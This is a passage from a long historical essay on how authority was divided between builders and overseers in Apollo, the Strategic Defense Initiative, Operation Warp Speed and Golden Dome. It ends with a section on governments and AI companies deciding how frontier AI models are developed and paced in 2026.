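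Holmes complained to reporters and members of Congress, and told Kennedy that more money could speed things up. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, Webb's staff obtained an unpublished quotation from a second *Time* article, in which Holmes called Webb "the major stumbling block" to reaching the Moon.

Kennedy took the idea of going faster seriously. He asked for a critical review of the whole space effort, and the Budget Bureau gave him its own cost figures and four alternative schedules. On 21 November 1962 he called Webb, Holmes, Wiesner and the others together and secretly recorded most of the discussion.

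The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* shows that the two NASA men disagreed about how much extra money would speed up the landing. Holmes's charts put the first landing in May 1967 with an extra $440 million and about six months later without it. Webb doubted that the money would bring the landing forward much. He thought a crash programme would go from one crisis to the next, and that companies would stop worrying about costs. Boeing had offered to put 7,000 people to work on the rocket's first stage when NASA wanted 3,900. McDonnell wanted to spend $25 million a month on Gemini, but Webb had told the company it could have $16 million.

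Seamans took a position between them. He said NASA could schedule an earlier date, but if a rushed programme ran into trouble, fixing it could take longer than working at a steadier pace. Kennedy also could not legally start spending before Congress voted unless he declared that national security required it, and his budget director, David Bell, was not sure that Kennedy could do so.

Holmes apologised during the meeting, probably for the article. He said his job was to say "how fast I think we can go for what dollars". This is a fair description of what a builder should tell an overseer, and Webb would have had little to complain about if Holmes had done only that. But Holmes had spent months campaigning for one option after his superior had turned it down.

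He also had a possible ally in Congress, Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on manned spaceflight and was eager to hold hearings on the extra money. Webb told Bell that Teague did not have the votes. Webb had cultivated the space committees himself, and until then they had approved NASA's requests unanimously. Rickover had kept his job for decades because Congress protected him from the Navy. Webb's subordinate could not rely on Congress in the same way, because Webb had stronger support there.

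### Webb and the President's priority

Kennedy then asked Webb whether he thought the lunar landing was NASA's top priority. "No, sir, I do not," Webb replied, adding that it was one of several. Kennedy told him that it should be. He said he was "not that interested in space" and that the cost could be justified only because the Soviet Union had made space a test of the two political systems.

Webb wanted the goal to be "preeminence in space", meaning leadership in science and technology as well as a Moon landing. Some of his reasons were technical. Nobody knew how well people could live without gravity for long periods, and projects outside Apollo were collecting information that its designers needed. He also had political reasons. He expected to lose support among scientists and industrialists if NASA became a single-purpose agency, and he thought contractors would quote the President against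 him whenever he refused them money.

Wiesner, who had fought Webb over the route to the Moon, now helped to distinguish the research needed for a safe landing from the rest of the science. "We don't know a damn thing about the surface of the Moon," he told Kennedy. He argued that the landing research must therefore have the highest priority too, while Kennedy could give the rest any priority he pleased. Kennedy largely accepted this, but he still thought the rest could wait six or nine months. He asked Webb to put his views in a letter.

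After Kennedy left the room, Webb told Bell that he had "no intention whatever" of letting Holmes cover overruns with money from other programmes. He did not want this to be confused "by anything the President may have said here today". Bell replied that "we all work for the President".

In *James E. Webb's Letter to President Kennedy of 30 November 1962*, written with Dryden and Seamans, Webb (1962) called the landing "of highest national priority" but said it would not by itself make the country preeminent. He noted that NASA's major hardware and flights outside the lunar programme, together with its university programme, cost $400 million that year, the same amount Apollo was short. To free that money, NASA would have to cancel all its planetary and astronomical flights and its weather and communications satellites. Even then it would save much less than $400 million, because it had already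 spent a good part of the year's budget.

This did not quite answer Kennedy, who had talked about delaying those programmes, not cancelling them. Bell had tried to explain the difference to Webb at the end of the meeting. Even so, Webb got nearly everything he wanted. Kennedy did not ask Congress for the money or speed up the landing, and by the following summer he was publicly talking about preeminence. Holmes resigned in June 1963 after further disputes with Webb.

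Webb did more than pass instructions from the President to the engineers. NASA's purpose was a policy question, and he changed the President's answer to it. He did this mostly as writers on civil-military relations recommend, by disagreeing with Kennedy in person and then, when Kennedy asked him to, in writing. His remarks to Bell are harder to defend. It isn't clear how quickly Webb would have carried out Kennedy's priority if Kennedy had insisted on it.

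Having one man control what the President heard also had a drawback. In the meeting Webb objected to the word "slip" and said of the 1967 date, "we're going to make it". Holmes was right that the programme was already slipping, and Kennedy might not have learned this so soon if Holmes had kept quiet. But Webb was probably right about the money. According to NASA's account, the lunar lander, which was not ready until the summer of 1969, held up the landing more than anything else, and money could not have solved its designers' problems.

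### The Centaur transfer

Shortly before the meeting, Webb had dealt with another case of a builder lobbying Congress. Centaur, an upper stage for rockets, burned liquid hydrogen, a powerful fuel that engineers had to store and pump at about minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit. Von Braun's centre in Alabama managed the project, which was late and in trouble. Von Braun showed little interest in it and wrote to Congress that he thought the government should cancel it.

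Webb took Centaur away from him and gave it to NASA's Lewis laboratory in Cleveland, under Abe Silverstein, who had long favoured hydrogen. Webb told Kennedy that Centaur would halve the cost of sending probes to the planets, from about $50 million each to $25 million. He added that NASA would learn to handle liquid hydrogen on a small rocket before using it in the upper stages of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket. Centaur helped with those stages, and it launched the Surveyor probes that tested the lunar surface before anyone landed.

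Von Braun knew as much about rockets as anyone in the country, and his doubts about Centaur deserved a hearing. But he did not have the authority to stop a project, and he had taken the question to Congress without going through Webb. Webb's response was much milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's treatment of Oppenheimer. Von Braun lost one project but kept his post, his security clearance and responsibility for the Saturn V. The transfer was a rebuke, but it also helped NASA by giving Centaur to people who wanted it to succeed.

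### Mueller's all-up tests

George Mueller, an engineer from a company that worked on missiles, replaced Holmes in September 1963. He ordered a review and found that at the current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. Holmes had wanted more money to solve this problem, but Mueller solved it by changing the tests.

The Saturn V had three stages, which fired in turn. Von Braun's engineers were used to testing a rocket one stage at a time, flying the first stage with dummy stages on top, then adding a working second stage, and so on. Mueller ordered them to use three working stages and a spacecraft on the first flight, an approach engineers called all-up testing.

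Suppose each new stage has an 80 per cent chance of working the first time. An all-up flight then has about a 51 per cent chance of complete success (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and if it succeeds, one launch has done what would otherwise take at least three. But if the first stage fails, it destroys two expensive stages that the engineers have learned nothing about. The method therefore makes sense only if ground tests have already found most of the faults.

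Mueller cut the planned uncrewed Saturn V flights from six to three, and NASA flew only two. The first, in November 1967, went very well. On the second, in April 1968, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. NASA's engineers decided they understood the faults, and in December three astronauts rode the third Saturn V around the Moon.

Delivery authority covers the number of test flights, so Mueller did not need Kennedy's or Johnson's permission to change it. But his decision also affected how much danger the crews would face. Kennedy had asked for a safe return without saying how safe, so NASA, under pressure from a political deadline, decided what risk was acceptable.

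In January 1967 a fire during a launch-pad test killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. President Johnson let NASA investigate the accident itself. In the foreword to Seamans's memoir, Harold Finger, a former colleague, praises the investigators' report as quick and thorough, and the redesigned spacecraft carried its crews safely. The precedent is still uncomfortable, because the people who had accepted the hazard were also responsible for finding out why.

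### What should follow Apollo

In February 1969 President Nixon asked a small group under Vice President Spiro Agnew to recommend what NASA should do after the Moon landings. Thomas Paine, who had succeeded Webb, was a member and wanted it to recommend a very ambitious program. Two weeks after Armstrong's landing, von Braun presented the group with a plan to put people on Mars in 1982. Seamans, another member and by then Secretary of the Air Force, advised against committing to Mars so soon.

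John Ehrlichman, a senior Nixon aide, recalled in his memoir *Witness to Power* (1982) that he told Agnew there was no money for a Mars mission and that the President did not want it among the recommendations. Nixon would have looked timid if he had rejected a formal proposal from his own vice president, so his staff tried to prevent one. The group's report of September 1969 offered Nixon a choice of programmes that included a space station and a reusable shuttle to supply it. The faster programmes would have reached Mars in the 1980s.

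Nixon gave his answer in March 1970. He said that spending on space must take its place within "a rigorous system of national priorities". He set no date for a Mars mission and did not approve the station. NASA's budget had been falling since the mid-1960s, and during 1970 the agency canceled three planned Moon landings. In January 1972 Nixon approved the shuttle, but without the station it was meant to serve. The last Apollo crew left the Moon that December.

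In 1969, much as in 1959, NASA's planners chose the next step that made technical sense to them and tried to have it ready for a president. They had far more experience and public admiration than a decade earlier, but the country had already won the race, and Nixon did not want another. Nixon's refusal is strong evidence that NASA's influence over national goals depended on what presidents wanted. It also meant that the country stopped using a rocket and a workforce that had taken most of a decade to build, a loss the overseers accepted despite the builders' warnings.

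### The five decisions

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Whether to build | Kennedy, with an option that NASA had prepared; Congress agreed after little debate |
| What it must do | Kennedy set the landing and the deadline, though NASA had chosen the goal first and loosened the date; Webb persuaded him to keep a broader space programme beside it |
| How to build it | NASA, including the route to the Moon and the number of test flights |
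| Whether and how to use it | Presidents used the landings for prestige; NASA planned the missions |
| When to stop | Nixon and Congress refused an equally large successor; NASA chose which landings to give up |

Apollo came closer to separating technical and policy authority than any of the nuclear programmes. Two presidents refused what the builders wanted, and a third accepted it for his own reasons. Webb stopped Holmes and von Braun from making policy through Congress, and he did so without driving away NASA's best engineers or taking over their designs. The separation was least clear in the second decision, because Kennedy, Johnson, Webb and NASA's planners all contributed to it, and Webb contributed more than his formal position would suggest.

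Much of this depended on Webb himself. No law gave NASA's head a fixed term or specified how he should handle a subordinate who talked to reporters. A weaker administrator might have lost to Holmes, and a stronger-willed one might have hidden more from Kennedy.

The goal also made the overseers' work easier. They could not judge the Saturn V's engines, but they and the television audience could tell whether a crew had landed on the Moon and come home before 1970. Presidents would have no comparably simple way to check whether a shield against nuclear missiles worked.

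## From missile defence to Warp Speed and Golden Dome, 1983 to 2026

In a speech on 23 March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He had no design for a missile defence system. Edward Teller, who had spent decades lobbying for the hydrogen bomb and against test bans, had urged him in person to pursue missile defence, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had recently told him the idea deserved more work. A few White House aides wrote the passage, and the secretaries of state and defense learned of it only days before the speech.

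The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its engineers imagined several layers of weapons, each shooting at whatever the previous layer had missed. If 8,000 warheads were launched and each of three layers stopped 90 per cent of those that reached it, 8 would get through (8,000 × 0.1^3). If each layer stopped 80 per cent, 64 would. More might get through in practice, because a decoy that fooled one layer might also fool the next. A president could not have learned from peacetime tests how many to expect.

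### An office with something to sell

In 1984 the Defense Department set up an office to run the research. Its director, General James Abrahamson, came from NASA's space shuttle programme and reported directly to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. The budget rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987, and every increase needed approval from a sceptical Congress. Abrahamson therefore had to make the public case for building a shield while managing the research into whether one could work.

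The two jobs sometimes merged. James Ionson, who ran the office's university grants, told a reporter in 1985 that the office was trying to sell something to Congress, and that research at a place like MIT was something real to sell. MIT's president, Paul Gray, publicly objected to what he saw as an attempt to imply the university's endorsement. Thousands of scientists signed a pledge to refuse the office's money, but staying out of a secret programme left them little chance of correcting its claims.

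The overseers had one good test for a missile defence, which Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, set out in February 1985. The defence had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and adding to it had to cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. Reagan adopted both conditions. But by 1987 Weinberger and Abrahamson wanted to start with rocket interceptors in orbit that would stop only part of a Soviet attack. Such a system might have made an attack harder to plan, but it would not have made nuclear weapons obsolete.

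### The X-ray laser letters

The Livermore weapons laboratory's most ambitious contribution was the X-ray laser. A nuclear bomb would explode in space and make metal rods emit beams of X-rays in the instant before the blast destroyed them. The first version was called Excalibur, and a far brighter one, Super-Excalibur, existed mainly as calculations.

Roy Woodruff ran Livermore's nuclear design work, but Teller wrote to senior officials without going through him. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review by Congress's auditors, Teller told George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, on 22 December 1983 that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction to say that there was "solid qualitative agreement", a looser match, and that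 many questions of physics remained open. Roger Batzel, the laboratory director, who had helped persuade President Carter against a test ban, preferred that Woodruff not send it. Batzel thought that Keyworth, a physicist, knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

A year later Teller wrote to Nitze that a single Super-Excalibur device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Nobody had yet run a nuclear test of the concept. Woodruff drafted another letter, in which he judged such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send it, because it also discussed funding and he thought such requests should go through the Energy Department. He did not dispute the physics.

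Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985 and later filed a grievance. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), he complained that Batzel had known what Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood were telling officials and had refused to pass on corrections.

The auditors' account was less one-sided. Woodruff had briefed Nitze for about two hours and had met Keyworth briefly. In a January 1984 memorandum, he himself had described two of the three measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The laboratory's official presentations had promised Excalibur on much the same timetable as Teller had, and the Livermore scientists the auditors interviewed disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. Representative Pete Stark demanded that GAO retract the report, but the agency stood by its conclusions, according to The Scientist (1989).

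However, the auditors took the laboratory's official statements as their standard and did not judge whether either side was right. The laboratory wanted money for the laser too, so its agreement with Teller is weak evidence that he was correct. Woodruff never reached Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller. In February 1986, more than a year after Teller's letter to Nitze, Batzel told a House committee that no data supported the desk-sized weapon.

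### Who could check the builders

The Energy Department asked John Foster and George Dacey to investigate Woodruff's allegations. Foster, who had approved Rickover's fast submarine in 1968, had helped found Livermore and later directed it. Dacey had been president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory. They found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken only for themselves. Officials who had heard the claims told Foster they did not feel misled. Dacey thought Batzel was entitled to ask Woodruff not to put his objections in writing, though he conceded that the record would have been more complete with them.

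Energy Secretary John Herrington sided with Teller despite his role as an overseer. "I put my money on Dr. Teller," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. He also thought SDI's opponents were using Woodruff.

Better checks came from outside the department. GAO (1986) had already described the X-ray laser as a research programme with many unresolved issues and reported that Livermore's own scientists questioned the accuracy of some of its data. The American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists in the United States, published a much broader study in April 1987. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the study group, which included staff from military laboratories and had access to secret information.

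The group studied lasers and particle beams and found that every existing candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. Chemical lasers, for instance, had passed 200 kilowatts, so a hundredfold increase would mean about 20 megawatts. Scientists still had to confirm many of the basic physical concepts behind X-ray lasers, more than three years after Teller had told Keyworth that only engineering remained. The group estimated that, even in the best circumstances, learning enough for an informed decision would take a decade or more of intensive research.

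SDI's supporters called the study too pessimistic and disputed some of its calculations. The study also left out the rocket interceptors that Abrahamson now wanted to deploy first, so it could not show that every kind of shield would fail. But it gave Congress an estimate from people who had seen the secret data, most of whom did not depend on the programme for their living.

The estimate was not published in time for the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, where the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. The physicists had already finished their report, but the Pentagon took about seven months to clear it for release. If the physicists were right, Gorbachev's limit would have held the programme back less than Reagan feared, though it would have ruled out useful tests in space. Reagan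 might well have refused even if he had seen the estimate.

The Clinton administration renamed the office in 1993 and turned it mainly towards defence against shorter-range missiles. SDI had spent about $30 billion and deployed no weapon in space.

### Operation Warp Speed

A vaccine is much easier to judge than a missile shield, because a trial can compare people who received it with people who did not. In May 2020 the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed. Its goal was to have 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine available by January 2021.

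Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, led the scientific side and advised on which vaccines to support. General Gustave Perna, who had run the Army's supply command, was responsible for logistics, from factory equipment to delivery. A board led by the health secretary, Alex Azar, and the defense secretary, Mark Esper, oversaw them. Its members included White House officials.

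Slaoui's team backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies, so that the failure of one technology would not end the programme. This precaution was sensible, because in December one of the six, made by Sanofi and GSK, fell behind after producing a weak response in older volunteers. The government also paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This could have wasted billions of dollars, but it saved months without shortening the trials.

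Slaoui still owned a large amount of GSK stock. As a contractor, he was not subject to the rules that might have forced a government employee to sell it, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, among others, objected. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not Slaoui or Perna, decided whether a vaccine was fit for use. The FDA regulates medicines and was not responsible for meeting the programme's deadline. Peter Marks, its chief vaccine regulator, had helped to conceive Warp Speed but left the programme within weeks so that he could judge its products.

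An independent regulator of this kind can set a standard before it knows who will meet it. In June 2020 the FDA said that a vaccine should prevent at least 50 per cent of cases, so neither Pfizer nor the White House could choose an easier test after seeing the results of Pfizer's trial. In the final analysis, 162 cases occurred among volunteers given a placebo and 8 in a vaccinated group of about the same size, so the vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of cases (1 − 8/162).

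### Two months of follow-up

In September 2020 the FDA also proposed requiring companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose before applying for emergency authorisation. Harmful reactions to vaccines usually appear within about six weeks, and the extra time would also show whether early protection was fading.

The condition made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November almost impossible. President Trump said the condition sounded like a political move and that the White House might not approve it. His staff held up the document. On 6 October the FDA published the same standard in briefing papers for its outside advisers. The White House cleared the document that day, and Trump called the rules a "political hit job".

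The builders sided with the regulator. Nine drug company chiefs had already pledged not to seek approval without large, high-quality trials, and Slaoui had said he would resign if politicians interfered. They had practical reasons as well as principles, because a vaccine that people distrusted would have been of limited use. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated fell from 72 per cent in May to 51 per cent in September.

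Delay mattered because Covid was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day by November. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November, reached the two-month mark later that month and applied on the 20th. The rule therefore delayed the application by at most 11 days, and Pfizer was still gathering manufacturing data during that time.

Trump had a stronger complaint about the timing of the results. Pfizer had planned a first analysis after 32 cases of Covid among its volunteers. After discussions with the FDA, it decided to wait for more cases, and it left samples untested for several days. Under the original plan, the positive results might have come before the election. The decision to wait was a cautious statistical choice that had a political effect, but there is no good evidence that anyone at Pfizer or the FDA wanted to hurt Trump.

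How long to wait before authorising a vaccine was partly a policy question, because it meant weighing the risk of unknown side effects against deaths from the disease. Congress had given the power of emergency authorisation to the health secretary, who had delegated it to the FDA. As secretary, Azar could lawfully have overruled the agency, though doing so would have been embarrassing.

The FDA had given way before. In March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted, and withdrew the authorisation in June. In August its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, greatly overstated the benefits of treating patients with blood plasma and had to apologise. The agency did better with vaccines because it had published a standard in advance, the companies supported it, and outside advisers would discuss the data in public. On 11 December, according to several news organisations,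 the White House chief of staff told Hahn to authorise Pfizer's vaccine that day or resign. Hahn disputed this. The FDA authorised the vaccine that night, but its advisers had already endorsed it by 17 votes to 4.

### Who went first

The states, not Slaoui or the FDA, decided who should be vaccinated first. On 1 December an advisory committee of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention voted 13 to 1 to recommend starting with health workers and residents of care homes. Some states departed from the committee's later advice. In January 2021 Azar urged the states to open vaccination to everyone aged 65 and over. As an overseer, he was entitled to change a priority that experts had recommended.

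The arrangement was weakest at the handover from Perna's team to the states. His team delivered the doses, but state and local health departments, which had received little money for the work, had to vaccinate people. In December Perna gave governors delivery forecasts that proved too high, and he apologised publicly. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year. By 30 December about 12 million doses had gone out, and fewer than 3 million people had received one.

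### Golden Dome's director

President Trump returned to missile defence with an executive order on 27 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). He listed the kinds of weapon he wanted, including some that would destroy missiles before or just after launch, and told the defense secretary to review who had the authority to build them quickly. The order changed national policy, which since the 2000s had been to prepare to stop a few missiles from a country like North Korea and to deter Russia and China with the threat of retaliation. Trump wanted a defence against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland". The policy that Congress had written into law still relied on deterrence against Russia and China that September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

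In May Trump put the cost at $175 billion and named General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force to lead the project, now called Golden Dome. The Senate confirmed him in July. According to the Department of Defense's *General Guetlein to Lead the Office of Golden Dome for America*, he reports directly to the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg. He therefore bypasses the chiefs of the armed services. Guetlein said the post came with a "whole list of authorities" from the defense secretary, as the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* (2025) reported.

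Guetlein described some of these powers in April 2026, in the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026). A memorandum from the defense secretary put the Missile Defense Agency, SDI's successor, under Guetlein's operational control. The agency's director, General Heath Collins, is dual-hatted, serving also as Guetlein's deputy for systems engineering, but as director he answers to the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. Collins's second post gives Guetlein control over an existing agency of about 9,000 people, whereas Rickover used his two posts to gain freedom from both of his employers.

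The shield will have a separate user. Guetlein called Northern Command, which defends North America, his "number one customer", and a task force there will operate the system, according to the Department of War (2026), a name the Defense Department now also uses. But a customer does not necessarily set the requirements. The Space Development Agency, which is building satellites to track missiles, also has military commands as its users. ExecutiveGov reported that GAO found these commands had little insight into how the agency set its requirements, and that the agency had been too optimistic about its technology.

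### What Congress paid for

Congress provided about $24 billion for Golden Dome in July 2025, before it had seen a design. It used reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority and bypasses the appropriations committees' usual yearly review. Guetlein could not brief legislators until September, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. He said secrecy was necessary to protect the system from adversaries. The restriction also kept him from lobbying Congress, but it left legislators without the facts about a project they were funding.

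Members of both parties complained about Golden Dome. The House Appropriations Committee said it did not know "what exactly [Golden Dome] entails", Roll Call (2025) reported, and a law signed that December requires the president to answer a dozen questions about the project every year. Appropriators still lacked a final design, a schedule and measures of performance when they wrote the 2026 spending bill, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*.

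The administration then asked for $17.5 billion for 2027, 98 per cent of it again through reconciliation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program*. At the April hearing, Senator Angus King called this money a "slush fund". Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's civilian head of space policy, replied that it gave the programme speed and flexibility. King said the same argument would apply to any weapon.

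Cost estimates show how little outsiders know about the programme. Guetlein now expects to spend $185 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office said that the shield could cost up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years and would probably still fail to stop an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon had rebuffed the budget office's repeated requests for a briefing, so the office based its estimate on the system in Trump's order, not the one Guetlein is building.

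Both estimates may therefore be reasonable, in which case the real system would do much less than the order requires. Berkowitz's testimony also suggests this. He told the senators that Golden Dome would defend against "accidental, unauthorized, rogue, decapitation, and coercive attacks", a list that leaves out a full-scale attack by Russia or China. There may be good reasons for a more limited shield, as there were for SDI's first phase. But how much of an attack to stop is a policy decision, and Congress has had no chance to debate it openly.

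By August 2026 Guetlein had become a public advocate for Golden Dome, warning that it would not exist unless Congress prioritized its funding (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026). He also admitted that the way the Pentagon requested money was a main cause of the problem (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). He was a manager giving fair warning to the people who controlled his budget, and he did not oppose the President's policy as Rickover sometimes had.

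That November, Senate appropriators offered $9.4 billion through the ordinary process and proposed closing the project's separate fund. They also asked for an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The White House meanwhile asked Congress to let Golden Dome spend $5 billion more under a temporary budget, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026).

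### The case for another Schriever

Some analysts think Guetlein needs more power. Thane Clare, a retired Navy captain, argued in 2025 for the Modern War Institute at West Point that Guetlein should stay in his post until the shield is working. Clare wanted him to have authority beyond the Defense Department, perhaps through posts in several other departments, and to speak freely to Congress on the President's behalf. Clare's models were Rickover and General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's first long-range missile programme from 1954.

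Schriever's main project was Atlas, a missile that could reach the Soviet Union from the United States. He practised concurrency, which meant designing the missile, testing it, setting up production and building its bases at the same time. At first dozens of offices could delay him, but in 1955 the Air Force adopted the Gillette Procedures, which let him take most decisions to two committees, one in the Air Force and one in the defense secretary's office. The first Atlas went on alert in 1959.

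*The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (Johnson 2002) credits Schriever's methods with producing a family of missiles and space rockets. But its foreword says that cutting red tape also removed some necessary checks, which led to a series of failed test flights and to cost overruns. Five of the first eight Atlas flights failed. Rockets often failed in the 1950s even under careful management, so missing reviews can't explain every loss.

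The Air Force responded with configuration control, which requires engineers to record and approve each design change so that all the parts still fit together. Johnson considers this essential to almost any development project. It matters even more with concurrency, because every late change must also be made to missiles and bases that already exist. In 1963 and 1964 four Atlas missiles exploded in their silos during fuelling exercises, and the Air Force retired the missile in 1965, after five years of development and about six years of service.

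That may still have been a good bargain. Eisenhower feared that the Soviet Union would deploy such missiles first, and he could not know in 1955 that the Soviet lead would prove imaginary. Schriever also had a fairly simple requirement. In 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann had advised that a missile with a hydrogen warhead only needed to land within two or three miles of its target, instead of within 1,500 feet. Each flight then gave the overseers some evidence of whether he was succeeding, whereas nobody can test Golden Dome against hundreds of real missiles.

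Clare is right that the director needs delivery authority. Golden Dome has to connect radars, satellites and interceptors that belong to all the armed services, and a director who could only make requests would probably fail. Guetlein has already given up his second job as the Space Force's deputy chief, as Clare recommended. His powers rest largely on a memorandum that another defense secretary could withdraw, so a fixed term like the one for the head of Naval Reactors would help. But the Pentagon hopes to finish the system in 2035. Guetlein was commissioned in 1991, according to the U.S. Space Force's *General Michael A. Guetlein*, so he would have served for 44 years by then. Schriever ran the missile programme for only about five years, so his career does little to support such a long tenure.

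Clare's other proposals would give the director authority beyond delivering the project. A director who spoke for the President to Congress and gave orders in other departments would have much of Rickover's influence without having earned it through decades of safe reactors. Guetlein's office already has few outside checks. The Missile Defense Agency conducts tests under his control, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half.

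### The five decisions

| Decision | Strategic Defense Initiative | Operation Warp Speed | Golden Dome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Reagan, with money from Congress | The Trump administration, with money from Congress | Trump; Congress paid before seeing a design |
| What it must do | Reagan in a phrase; Weinberger and Abrahamson later settled for a partial defence | The administration set the number of doses and the date; the FDA set the standard for safety and effectiveness | Trump in broad terms; Guetlein's office in detail and mostly in secret |
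| How to build it | Abrahamson's office and the laboratories | Slaoui, Perna and the companies | Guetlein, with the Missile Defense Agency |
| Whether and how to use it | Never arose, because nothing was ready | The FDA authorised; an advisory committee, Azar and the states set priorities | The President and Northern Command, once there is something to use |
| When to stop | Congress limited the money; the Clinton administration ended the programme | The administration, though a failed trial or an FDA refusal could end any one vaccine | Congress could cut the money; Guetlein's office expects to decide on the space interceptors |

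Of the three programmes, Warp Speed had the best division of authority. Slaoui and Perna had wide freedom over delivery, while the FDA, which did not report to them, judged the vaccines. It was also the easiest case, because the FDA already existed, had its own experts and knew how to assess vaccines. Reagan had no comparable body to judge missile defence, and the outside physicists who came closest to filling that role needed the Pentagon's permission to publish.

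Golden Dome looks more like SDI than Warp Speed, and the decision on the space interceptors will show how much that matters. Companies are competing for prizes by building prototypes, and Guetlein has said that production must wait until the interceptors prove effective and affordable. "At that point, we will then make a decision," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, without specifying who "we" were. If his office both runs the competition and judges the result, it will combine the roles that Pfizer and the FDA held separately. The cost estimate that Senate appropriators want would give Congress an independent check on the price, but lawmakers would still have to rely on the builders to learn whether the interceptors work.

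## Plans for a government-led AGI project, 2024 to 2026: who would build and who would decide

President Trump chose to build Golden Dome, and Congress paid for it. Private companies have made most of the equivalent choices about AI. Firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide whether to train a more capable model, what it should be able to do, how to build it, who may use it and when to hold it back. Because they spend investors' money, they don't need Congress to fund them, and they don't need a federal licence to begin. Since 2024 several people have proposed that governments take over some or all of these decisions. Most of them describe how to get AGI built in much more detail than who would decide what to do with it.

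### What the companies decide now

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model reliably do what people intend). Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making AI more capable.

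Presidents and legislatures usually decided when to stop the earlier projects, whereas Anthropic itself set these limits and can lift them. The limits may also achieve little on their own. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

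On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. The suggested measure was perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Setting a limit on what AI may do is a policy decision, like setting an acceptable rate of reactor meltdowns, but here builders were proposing the limit and arguing about how to measure it.

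Anthropic also drafted a confidential bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The government would have carried the burden of proof, probably relying on evidence that the company held, whereas in Operation Warp Speed Pfizer had to convince the FDA that its vaccine was safe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic promised to rewrite. Companies often draft bills, and Congress can ignore them, so Anthropic was exercising influence rather than authority.

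The White House has so far preferred to let AI companies supervise themselves. An executive order of June 2026 called on the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

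### The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

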